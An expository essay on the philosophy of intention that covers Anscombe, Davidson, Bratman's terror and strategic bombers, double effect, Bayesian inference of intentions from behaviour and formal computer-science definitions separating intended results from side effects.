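# Doing and intending: how an action's place in a plan can be inferred from behaviour

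## What it is to do something and what it is to intend it

An intention is what an agent (a person, or anything else that can act) means to do or bring about. People use the idea to distinguish murder from a fatal accident, for example, or a lie from a mistake. Nobody sees another person's intention directly, so people infer it from what they can see, such as an arm going up or a light coming on in a window across the street. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what an intention is. Judges, psychologists and, lately, researchers who test AI systems have the more practical problem of telling what intention, if any, a given piece of behaviour came from.

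Much of the vocabulary for both problems comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a short and difficult book. Anscombe taught at Oxford and was a close friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held a rival theory, called her book the most important philosophical work on action since Aristotle.

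### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone else has put a slow poison in the source, whose effects nobody notices until it is too late to cure them. The people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime and their families, and the poisoner has calculated that if they die, better men will take over. He has explained all this to the man at the pump.

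The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. All four descriptions are true, and in Anscombe's view they describe one action rather than four simultaneous ones. In these circumstances, moving his arm is pumping, and pumping is filling the cistern with poisoned water, so he does not finish moving his arm before he starts pumping.

The descriptions of what the man is doing have an order, which we can find by repeatedly asking him why. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. Each answer gives the intention with which he does the thing before it, and the last answer applies to every earlier step, so he is also moving his arm in order to poison the household. If we ask why he is poisoning them, he answers that he wants better men in government. That is a further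 intention, an aim beyond the action, because nothing happening at the pump amounts to it yet.

Plenty of other true descriptions have no place in this order. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, Anscombe adds that the man's arm is casting a shadow on a rockery, where it looks like a face, and that the pump is clicking out a rhythm. Ask him why he is beating out that rhythm and he will say that he didn't know he was. For Anscombe, that reply rejects the question. Her proposal is that an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it under that description, where the question asks for a reason, as opposed to a cause or a piece of evidence. Someone who did not know he was doing the thing can reject the question, and so can someone who did it involuntarily. (She saw that the appeal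 to involuntariness threatens a circle, since "involuntary" is very close to the idea she was trying to explain.)

Whether a person knows what he is doing also depends on how the action is described. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, even though these are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father. So we can't answer "did he do it on purpose?" until we know which description of the action is meant.

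If the poisoner had not told the man at the pump about the poison, the man would move his arm in the same way and the water would be just as deadly, but he would not be poisoning anybody intentionally. An observer across the yard could not tell the two cases apart by watching the handle.

### Five cases at a light switch

Most actions have lower stakes than this, and a light switch is enough to separate five cases that observers can easily confuse.

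Someone carrying laundry down the hall accidentally hits the switch with an elbow, and the light comes on. If asked "why did you do that?", they can give a cause (a full basket) but no reason. Anscombe gives the example of a person who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump. The result of an action may not show whether it was intended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two climbers who fall to their deaths, one who loses the will to live and lets go of the rock on purpose, and one who merely loses his grip.

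Habitual actions are harder to classify as intentional or not. A man whose kitchen bulb blew last week still presses the switch whenever he walks in. The doorway triggers the movement, even though its result is now worth nothing to him. This insensitivity to the result's value distinguishes a habit from behaviour that is merely quick and well practised, which a person would stop once it had no point. The man might well say "I don't know why I did that", and Anscombe counts this among the replies that do not reject her question "Why?". So perhaps a person can do something out of habit and still do it on purpose, in a thin sense, even if it isn't a step towards anything he now wants.

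A two-year-old who flicks a switch on and off because it is fun does it on purpose, but for its own sake and not as a means to anything else. Anscombe also accepts "for no particular reason" as a reply to the question "Why?", so idle doodling can be intentional. Chains of reasons have to stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a series in which a person does A in order to do B, and B in order to do C, until she reaches something that she does for itself. It doesn't follow that anything can come at the end of the series. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, a man's reason for what he is doing is to get all his green books up on a roof, and learning this leaves his behaviour as baffling as before.

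More often, people press a switch as a means to something else. A woman turns on the bedroom light to read. She may be reading to pass an exam on Friday, and taking the exam to get a job. Pressing the switch then has a place in a plan, a structure of ends and steps that she is committed to and that guides her later choices. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on such plans.

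She also knows that the light will wake her husband. She does not want to wake him, and his waking does not help her read. It is a foreseen side effect, a result she expects that is neither her end nor a means to it. Side effects can also be unforeseen. In Davidson's version of the light switch example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips the switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar, all with one movement, and only the first two are intentional. If that burglar were outside the reading woman's window, her one press of a finger would be a means to having light, would wake her husband as she expected, and would alert a burglar she knew nothing about. The five cases sort actions under descriptions, so a single movement can belong to more than one of them.

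Philosophers disagree about whether people bring about foreseen side effects intentionally, and the pump case is one example. Anscombe changes the story so that the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On her account, that sort of answer would not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention says the opposite about nearly the same case, in which a man paid to pump carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intentionally". Neither side counts the poisoning as part of what the hired man intends, if his story is true, and that is what matters to an observer who wants to know an action's place in a plan. His story may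 not be true, however, and Anscombe next asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are.

The distinction mattered morally to her. In 1956 she had opposed Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree because the atomic bombings killed innocent people as a means to an end, which she called murder. She did not consider a careful attack on munitions factories murder, even if its planners knew for certain it would kill some innocent people.

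### Three uses of "intention"

The word "intention" causes some confusion because a person can intend to do something later, do something intentionally, or do it *with* a certain intention. The Stanford entry on intention illustrates all three with its own writing. The writer intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing intentionally, and is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence.

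In that example all three occur together, but they do not always. Somebody may intend to write a book review and not yet have opened the book, so there is an intention for the future but nothing for an observer to see. A person who has bought flour and eggs to bake next week has taken preparatory steps, though it would be odd to say that the baking has begun. The doodler acts intentionally, with no further intention.

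Anscombe found it implausible that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains that it does not seem much like "bank", which has unrelated meanings. An account of any one use of "intention" ought to explain its close relation to the other two.

An agent's own words also need interpreting, because the same sentence about the future can express an intention or make a prediction. Suppose a student says "I am going to fail this exam". If she backs it up with "I've failed every other one in this class", she is giving evidence that she will fail, so she was making a prediction. If she backs it up with "I really want to annoy my parents", she is giving a reason for failing, so she was expressing an intention.

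### Treating an intention as a hypothesis

Anscombe thought that other people can make out quite a lot of what someone intends. Anyone who describes what a man is doing will mostly list things he is doing intentionally, and will often get them right without any special checking. She held that an inquiry into intention should begin with what a man actually does rather than with the contents of his mind. Speaks objects that, on one reading, this confuses how we find something out with what it depends on. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, but it doesn't follow that electrons depend on blips.

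For an observer the comparison is more useful than the quarrel. An intention can play the part of the electron: a hypothesis that makes some observations more probable than others. The arithmetic for weighing such a hypothesis is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. (Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or a probability of 20%.) In this form the rule is:

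posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds between two hypotheses before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds once the observer has taken it into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The more familiar version of the rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this formula for one hypothesis by the same formula for the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form.

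Suppose somebody in the house opposite flicks a light switch three times, and we want to know whether it is a signal to a person outside. We'll use made-up numbers and set the prior odds of a signal at 1 to 4. A person who is signalling would flick three times with probability 0.6, and a person who is not would do so with probability 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

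Counting gives the same result. Suppose 20 of 100 houses are signalling and 80 are not. Three flicks come from 12 of the 20 and from 4 of the 80, so 12 of the 16 houses with three flicks are signalling.

The calculation needs a rival hypothesis, because the 0.6 is useless by itself. If people who were not signalling also flicked three times with probability 0.6, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 4, however much the flicks looked like a code. The calculation also needs priors. The same three flicks raise the probability of signalling to only about 11% on a street where one house in a hundred sends signals, but to about 92% from even odds. Two observers with different priors can therefore agree about everything they saw and calculate correctly, yet disagree about what it meant.

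Above all, the calculation needs a view of what each hypothesis predicts, and this is harder than it looks. "Not a signal" lumps together several quite different stories. Suppose that 5 of the 80 houses that are not signalling have a loose bulb, which leads people to flick three times with probability 0.65, while in the other 75 the probability is 0.01. The average over all 80 is still 0.05. But an observer who finds out that the bulb is sound should now use 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 60 and the odds of a signal go to 15 to 1, or about 94%. If the bulb turns out to be loose, the ratio is slightly below 1, and the flicks are no evidence of a signal at all. (Both sums assume that signallers have loose bulbs as often as anyone else, and flick three times with probability 0.6 regardless.)

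Suppose the light flicks three times again on Tuesday. If a bulb that was loose on Monday is still loose, the two nights together bring the odds of a signal only to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, on the figures above. Most of the houses where the light flicked three times on Monday without a signal had loose bulbs, and those are the houses where it is likely to happen again. We therefore can't multiply by 12 a second time, which would give 36 to 1.

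These likelihoods are guesses, but a researcher might compute them from a model of how people choose actions to reach their goals. Even without a model, we can sometimes tell that an observation won't help. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the man at the pump is only filling the cistern or means to poison the household. Both hypotheses predict with about the same probability that his arm will go up and down. The likelihood ratio for each stroke is therefore close to 1, and watching him pump all afternoon would leave the observer's odds roughly unchanged. To shift them, the observer would have to see the man do something that one hypothesis makes more probable than the other.

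## What philosophers say sets an intended action apart

A man pumping water to poison a household and a man pumping only to fill its cistern move their arms alike, so an observer needs to know what else would differ. That depends partly on what an intention is. If it is a state of mind that sets the arm moving, it may leave no trace beyond the movement. If it is a commitment to a plan, it should also affect what the man does when the pump breaks or the household goes away for a month. Anscombe held neither view, and denied that an intention is a separate thing behind the movement.

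### Anscombe: an order of reasons

Anscombe's test is that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it. She meant this as an account of what intentional action is, not as a rough guide to something hidden. She argued that when we call an action intentional, we do not mention any extra feature that it has at the time. Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, explains that for her the intention is an aspect of the act and not an earlier event that causes it. So the man who means to poison the household differs from the ignorant man in his reasons for pumping, and need not differ in any inner event that accompanies each stroke.

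For Anscombe, the question "Why?" can apply to an action even when the answer is "for no particular reason". This seems odd if the question asks for a reason, but she compares it with asking a man how much money is in his pocket. That question still applies to him if the answer is "none".

The answer "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. A person may tap a pencil for no particular reason, but if he spends a week digging a trench across his lawn and gives the same answer, we know what his words mean but we don't understand him. Anscombe argued that if nobody ever had any other answer to give, there would be no question "Why?" and no intentional action. Some chains of reasons must therefore exist, although she criticised the Aristotelian proof that a man's actions have a final end.

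Her account also allows for reasons that are not about a future result. Someone who says "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason for the killing but need not expect anything to come of it. An observer who tries to explain every action by the future state it would produce will misunderstand revenge, which is fully intentional.

On Anscombe's account, a person who does one thing so that another will happen can't keep acting for that purpose while accepting that it won't happen. An observer can therefore expect the person to respond to news that it won't. If a woman pressing a light switch in order to read is told that the power is off, she has to stop, dispute the news or have some other reason for pressing it.

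We should also expect her to correct mistakes by changing what she does to fit her plan. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, recounts Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

Both men at the pump will correct many of the same problems. If the cistern leaks, each will look for the leak, because each intends to fill it. Their behaviour will differ only when something affects the poisoning but not the filling. If somebody announces that the poison has washed out of the source, for example, the innocent man will keep pumping, but the poisoner will no longer have a reason to.

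### Davidson: the right cause

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Suppose a woman wants to put up a shelf and also wants to annoy her neighbour. She knows that drilling on Sunday morning will do both, and she drills. She may have acted on only one of these reasons, and we can't tell which just from the fact that both fit the action.

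Kieran Setiya's Stanford entry on intention describes the cause of an intended action as a pair of mental states, a "pro-attitude" towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. Wanting is the usual pro-attitude, but feeling obliged counts too. Davidson called the pair a primary reason. It rationalises the action, meaning that it shows what counted in the action's favour from the agent's point of view, and it also causes the action.

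An observer who accepts this should expect conduct to change when a belief or a desire in the pair changes. If the woman is drilling to put up the shelf, she will drill even when she believes the neighbour is away, and she will stop if somebody gives her a bookcase. If she is drilling to annoy him, she will stop when she believes he is away, and she will carry on even if she gets a bookcase. But on an ordinary Sunday, when the neighbour is at home and the books are on the floor, both hypotheses predict that she will drill.

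Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his hold would rid him of them. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip gives way. *On deviant causal chains*, a paper on the example, points out that the climber's belief and desire both rationalise and cause the loosening, so a simple causal theory counts it as intentional. But he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call the way his belief and desire caused the loosening a deviant causal chain.

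Requiring the mental state to cause the movement directly doesn't separate the climber's case from intended action, because nerves and muscles come between the intention and the result in every bodily movement. A more promising reply treats two sorts of deviance separately. When a person does one thing by means of another, events have to follow his plan, at least roughly. In an example that Davidson borrowed, a man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim. The man wanted the death and caused it, but not in the way he planned.

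The climber's case needs a different explanation, because he doesn't loosen his hold by means of another action. Several philosophers, including Irving Thalberg and Alfred Mele, appeal to guidance, the idea that an intention keeps directing an intentional movement while it happens. A man who is deliberately letting go will open his fingers wider if the rope catches on his glove and close them again if his companion finds a foothold, whereas the frightened climber's fingers won't adjust in either case.

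Not everyone thinks this is enough. Anscombe was among those who thought the problem hopeless, and Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of cause. *On deviant causal chains* argues that the theory doesn't need a general criterion for deviance. Some philosophers instead take acting intentionally as basic and treat a mere intention as what is left when the action fails, much as some theorists of knowledge treat mere belief as knowledge gone wrong.

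Whether or not guidance completes Davidson's theory, it is the most useful of these replies for an observer because it predicts a visible difference. Setiya gives the case of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. An observer could expect a deliberate signal to stop once the confederate has nodded, whereas nervous shaking might well continue or get worse.

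The theory also did not account for intentions that have not yet led to action. A person can intend to do something next month and take no step towards it, so there is no action yet for the belief and desire to cause. By 1978 Davidson accepted that an intention is a state in its own right, and he identified it with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people choose between options that they judge equally good. In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay and will starve if it waits until it judges one better. A person in that position just picks a bale and then intends to eat that one, although he still judges the two equally good.

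### Bratman: plans and the two bombers

On Bratman's view, the person who picks has made a commitment. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls people planning creatures. They settle some things in advance and arrange others around them, which lets them coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires do not. A man can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. But if he *intends* to do both, he is irrational, because the two intentions form a plan that is impossible to carry out. Bratman calls this the demand for strong consistency. If a person's beliefs are true, it should be possible to carry out all of that person's intentions together. Bratman doesn't require the person to be confident of doing so. A forgetful cyclist can intend to stop at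 the bookstore on the way home without believing that he will remember.

Bratman's best-known example comes from his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces it. Two pilots each plan to help win a war by dropping bombs to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrifying the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about this and has decided that the enemy's loss of the plant outweighs the children's deaths.

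The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses a similar pair of pilots to illustrate the doctrine, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology, particularly in what about Terror Bomber makes the deaths an intended means.

His answer is that an intention plays three roles, and in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* Di Nucci applies each to the pilots. First, an intention gives the agent problems to solve, so Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use in order to kill the children. Second, it rules out plans that conflict with it. If moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he can't plan to move them while he still intends to kill the children. Third, it guides his effort.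 If he learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to keep track of them and take his bombs there.

Strategic Bomber's attitude to the deaths plays none of these roles. He does not work out how to kill the children. If a troop movement would empty the school, that gives him no reason to reject it, and it is presumably a point in favour, since he has worried about the children. If the children moved, he would not follow them, although he would follow the munitions.

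Bratman's account gives an observer more to look for than any other in this section. The observer may learn very little from a raid that goes to plan, since either pilot can destroy a school. They can learn more from the preparations and from occasions when something goes wrong. Even then, a single sign can mislead. If Strategic Bomber has studied the school timetable, he may want to attack while the building is empty. The observer needs to know whether he uses the timetable to cause the deaths or to avoid them.

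Learning that a pilot did not intend the deaths also does not settle what he would have been willing to do. Bratman remarks that Strategic Bomber might be just as willing to bomb the school if that were the only raid open to him. Di Nucci uses this to object to the doctrine of double effect. The story leaves open whether Terror Bomber has a munitions plant to attack, and what each pilot believes would weaken the enemy. Di Nucci argues that if both pilots believe both raids would work, the moral difference comes from Terror Bomber's choice of a plainly worse target. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might have done exactly what Terror Bomber did, had he shared Terror Bomber's beliefs.

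These are objections to the moral doctrine, and Di Nucci accepts that the three roles do not depend on what details we add to the story. Even if the enemy stores the munitions under the school, only Strategic Bomber will be thinking about which bombs go deep enough. But an observer who has established what a pilot intended in one raid should not assume that he would refuse a different one.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

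Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, even though Bomber does not intend to kill them. This would be a contradiction if a person intended whatever he did intentionally. Bratman calls this natural assumption the Simple View, and argues against it with an example involving two video games.

A man is playing a game in which he steers a missile into a target. He is good at it, but the game is hard and he doubts he will succeed. If he hits the target through his own skill, in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. Now suppose he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He knows the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same moment. He gets a reward for hitting either one.

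Trying for both targets makes sense. Suppose he has an independent 30% chance of hitting each one (the numbers are invented). His chance of the reward is 30% if he plays one game, but if he plays both, his chance of hitting exactly one target is 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Playing both is therefore better even if hitting both targets always shuts the machines down.

Suppose the player hits target 1. He does so intentionally, just as he did when playing one game. According to the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it. But he was trying equally hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that as well. He knew he could not hit both. His intentions would therefore be inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would be irrational, which he plainly isn't. Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player intended something, perhaps to try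 for each target, but he did not intend to hit target 1.

A defender of the Simple View might answer that what the player did intentionally was hit *one of the two targets*, not target 1 in particular, and that he intended to do exactly that. This would be right about a man with a single gun who can only fire at a pair of targets standing close together. But the video game player adjusts one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

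Another defence questions the demand that intentions be consistent. Setiya reports Hugh McCann's objection that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. The player is in a state that leads him to steer the missile towards target 1 and take the means to hitting it, but Bratman won't call that state an intention to hit target 1. We could call it one, and say that rational people normally keep their intentions consistent but may sometimes have good reason not to. Or we could say that the player partly intends to hit each target, as people partly believe things. So the example doesn't refute the Simple View outright, but anyone who keeps the view must accept one of these consequences.

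Bratman proposes that, at least in the central cases, a person who does something intentionally intends *something*, but not necessarily the thing he does. A marathon runner expects to wear down his sneakers but doesn't intend to. If he intended to reach the track by nine, he would be disposed to look for ways of getting there by then, but he isn't disposed to look for ways of wearing down his sneakers. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices as he runs that he is ruining them, however, Bratman thinks we would say that he wears them down intentionally. Bratman calls the things that an agent might do intentionally in carrying out an intention that intention's "motivational potential", and he admits that the term is a placeholder for an explanation. He is also unsure about a person who catches a ball that someone unexpectedly throws to him, because the catch is intentional but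 there may be no intention behind it.

An observer therefore needs different evidence to tell whether someone did something on purpose and what he intended. The way the player steers shows that a hit on target 1 would be no accident. To find out whether he intends to hit it, she also has to look at his other plans, because on Bratman's account a rational player who intended to hit target 1 would not also try to hit target 2.

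### Things done for their own sake

Bombers and gamers act in order to achieve something, but some actions are their own end. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making, which has an end beyond itself, from doing, in which acting well is itself the end. A shipbuilder works for the sake of the ship and has finished when the ship is ready. Acting justly is a kind of doing, because its end is the just action itself and not a separate product. Aristotle was mainly thinking of good conduct, but the distinction also applies to pastimes, such as singing in the bath.

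An observer can expect different behaviour from someone who acts for a further end than from someone who acts for the action's own sake. A man walking to the shops will usually accept a lift from a neighbour, and he tends to take the short way. A man out for a walk will decline the lift, and he may go the long way round and end up where he started. People can also act for both reasons at once. Somebody who builds a boat because he enjoys building and also wants a boat might turn down the gift of a finished one and still be upset if his own sank.

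Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) drew attention to actions that fit neither description well. An angry person kicks a table, or gouges out the eyes in a picture of someone she hates. She knows what she is doing and does it on purpose, but she isn't trying to achieve anything by it, and it would be strange to say she values gouging pictures for its own sake. She does it because she is in the grip of an emotion. Hursthouse called such actions *arational*, meaning the agent does them intentionally but not for a reason.

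Actions like gouging a picture in anger are a problem for Davidson, whose theory requires a belief that shows the point of the action. The angry woman doesn't believe that gouging the picture will hurt the person in it, which is the obvious candidate. A follower of Davidson could reply that she wants to gouge the picture and believes that she is doing so. But a similar desire and belief can be cited for any intentional action, so they don't explain why she did this one.

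Hursthouse's examples may not all be the same kind of action. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, argue that some are ordinary means to an end, and compare others to the displacement behaviour that animals show when their motives are thwarted or conflict. The proposals suggest different things to look for. If a man kicks the table to frighten the people in the room, he should do it less when he is alone. If he kicks it simply because he is angry, having an audience should matter less, and he should lose interest in the table as he calms down.

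### Thompson: explaining an action by a larger one

In Anscombe's example, the man at the pump mostly explains one action by another. Michael Thompson built a theory of action on explanations of this kind. A man asked why he is breaking eggs may say "because I want to make an omelette", which refers to a state of mind, or "because I'm making an omelette", which refers to a larger action that includes breaking the eggs. Thompson calls the first answer "sophisticated" and the second "naive", and he thinks the naive one is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* names him and Candace Vogler as the most prominent advocates of a "calculative" view of action.

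Thompson holds that to intend to do something is to be already on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made, and not to have a mental state that stands behind the action. Ordinary English gives this some support, since a man can say on Monday that he is visiting the zoo on Thursday. The view would also explain why what people intend is always to do something, and why "he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette" seems to entail "he is breaking eggs because he intends to make one".

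Setiya raises several difficulties that make it doubtful that naive explanations can replace intentions as mental states altogether, though they do not show that such explanations are wrong or unhelpful. In one case, a man sets out to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. He can no longer take the shortest route, so it is hard to say that he is on the way to doing so. But he still intends to, and we need to mention that intention to make sense of where he is going. Other intentions have more complicated content. A woman may intend not to get hit by a car on the way home, and to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, but there is no obvious action that she is now in the middle of.

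An observer can use Thompson's idea without settling that dispute. She can ask what a person is in the middle of doing, rather than what mental state he is in, and each possible answer lets her predict what he will do next. A man breaking eggs may be making an omelette or a cake. If he then reaches for the flour, a cake becomes much more likely. If the telephone interrupts him, we'd expect him to resume where he stopped. Bratman would expect the same of a man with a plan, so such evidence helps to identify the larger project but does not favour one philosopher over the other.

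### Does the terror bomber intend deaths?

An observer who has seen enough to be sure that a pilot is Terror Bomber may still not know exactly what the pilot intends. Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber doesn't need anybody to die. As McMahan relates the argument, he needs the civilians only to *appear* dead for long enough to have the intended effect on the enemy government. *Quinn on Double Effect* adds that it wouldn't harm his plans if they came back to life after the war. So perhaps he intends only that they seem dead, and foresees their real deaths as a side effect, just as Strategic Bomber does.

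This is hard to believe, but it is also hard to say what is wrong with it. Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, which discusses Bennett's example, describes the task as properly distinguishing closely related parts of an action.

The name comes from one kind of reply, which is that Terror Bomber certainly intends to bomb the civilians, and bombing people is so closely connected with killing them that intending the one amounts to intending the other. Anyone who gives this reply has to say how close the connection must be. If it is enough that one result is certain to accompany another, the distinction between the two pilots disappears, because Strategic Bomber is certain that bombing the plant will also destroy the school, and so he intends the deaths too.

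Alexander Pruss offers a simpler answer in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. The bomber has to make the civilians seem dead, and he has chosen to do so by killing them. Killing them is therefore his means, and he intends it. This works well for the bomber, but Pruss concedes that it won't handle more sophisticated cases. Suppose someone has a reason to kill the first mammal he sees, and it turns out to be a human. His plan requires a dead mammal, and the fact that this one is a person plays no part in it.

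*Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills 2007) uses Bratman's conception of intention to distinguish what a person intends from what she merely foresees. On this conception, she intends the effects she chose her plan to bring about. Someone who drives to the shops for food intends to get food and merely foresees that she will wear down her tyres, because that is not why she made the trip. The definition is easy to apply here, but in the Terror Bomber case we still have to decide whether the bomber chose the raid in order to kill people or in order to make them seem dead.

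Watching Terror Bomber probably would not show whether he intends to kill people or only to make them seem dead. Suppose a survivor crawls away unseen, and the enemy takes him for dead. If Terror Bomber learns of this and lets the survivor go, he may still have intended to kill him, because someone who kills only as a means has no reason to continue once he has what he wanted. Suppose instead that Terror Bomber compares two bombs to see which is more lethal. He could be working out how to kill people, or how to make them seem dead by the only method he has. Either description fits, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

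Offering him a convincing false report of the deaths in place of the raid would not help either. He should accept it on either description of his intention, and if he refused, we would learn only that he had some further reason for wanting people dead. An observer could know every step of his plan, and what he would do if any step failed, without knowing which description is correct.

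## Formal definitions that separate intended results from side effects

Bratman's account describes what an observer can look for when a pilot prepares a raid or changes course, but it doesn't give a rule for sorting intended results from the rest. Computer scientists have tried to write such rules, some because they wanted software agents that stick to their plans, and others to settle what an automated system was aiming at when it did harm. Bratman's two bombers are a good test case because both pilots are sure that the children will die, yet a working rule has to count the deaths as intended for Terror Bomber and as a side effect for Strategic Bomber.

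### Intention as a persistent goal

In the best-known early attempt, *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to build Bratman's idea of intention as commitment out of two simpler attitudes, belief and choice. Their main building block is the *persistent goal*. A woman has a persistent goal of having a blue kitchen if she believes it is not blue yet, it becomes blue in every future she is choosing, and she will not drop the goal until she believes either that the kitchen is blue or that it never will be. She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it right after believing she was about to do it.

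The clause about belief excludes lucky accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, but he did not know he was about to kill him, so he has not carried out his intention.

Side effects are harder. Cohen and Levesque represent belief and choice by sets of possible courses of events. A person believes whatever is true in all the courses of events she thinks possible, and chooses whatever is true in all the ones she is choosing. She can choose only from those she thinks possible, so the second set lies inside the first. Suppose Strategic Bomber is certain that destroying the munitions factory will kill the children. The children then die in every course of events he is choosing, so by this definition he has chosen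 their deaths, along with everything else he is sure will follow. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side effect or "package deal" problem.

Cohen and Levesque avoid this problem by requiring an intended result to be a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until he believes it has been achieved or has become impossible. If Strategic Bomber hears before take-off that the school has closed for the holidays, he will stop choosing futures in which the children die, although he does not believe that their deaths have happened or have become impossible. Their deaths were therefore not a persistent goal. Bratman similarly remarks that Strategic Bomber would not follow the children to another school.

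But the escape works only if something changes his beliefs. In a raid that goes to plan, he expects the deaths from beginning to end, and his "goal" of killing the children lasts until he believes that they are dead. That meets every condition for a persistent goal, so the definition, applied strictly, does not distinguish him from the other pilot. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, who repaired other parts of the theory in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), admit that the theory avoids intended side effects "for the wrong reasons".

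Singh objected that an agent in Cohen and Levesque's theory cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something she believes is not yet true, and she has just done it. Creel and colleagues repair the theory by proposing that people intend an action together with an outcome, so a lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke. They conclude that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. This is a serious drawback, because it rules out by definition a two-year-old who flicks a light switch on and off for fun.

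Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire. Strategic Bomber can then intend to destroy the factory, and believe that this will kill the children, without intending their deaths. The verdict is right, but only because the modeller can stipulate what the pilot intends, so the model doesn't help an observer find out what he intends.

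### Would he still bother?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a simpler idea. If an agent acts in order to bring something about, the agent should lose that reason to act once it is going to happen anyway. The test requires a causal model (a list of variables and which ones affect which), the agent's own probabilities, and a utility for each way things could turn out, which is a number for how good the agent considers it. It also assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

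Some invented figures show how the test works for Strategic Bomber. Destroying the factory is worth 10 to him, the children's deaths are worth -2, and flying the mission is worth -1. Bombing is therefore worth 7 and staying at home 0, so he bombs. If the factory were going to blow up whatever he did, staying at home would be worth 10, more than the 7 from bombing. He would stay at home, so the factory's destruction counts as intended. If the children were going to die whatever he did, staying at home would be worth -2. He would still bomb, so their deaths do not count as intended.

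For Terror Bomber, the 10 comes from the enemy's loss of morale, which the deaths cause. If the deaths are certain anyway, the loss of morale follows even if he stays at home, so staying at home is worth 10 - 2 = 8. That is better than the 7 from bombing, so he intended the deaths.

| What will happen anyway | Value of staying at home for Strategic Bomber | Value of staying at home for Terror Bomber |
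|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The 10-point result (loss of the factory, or of morale) | 10 | 10 |
| The deaths | -2 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

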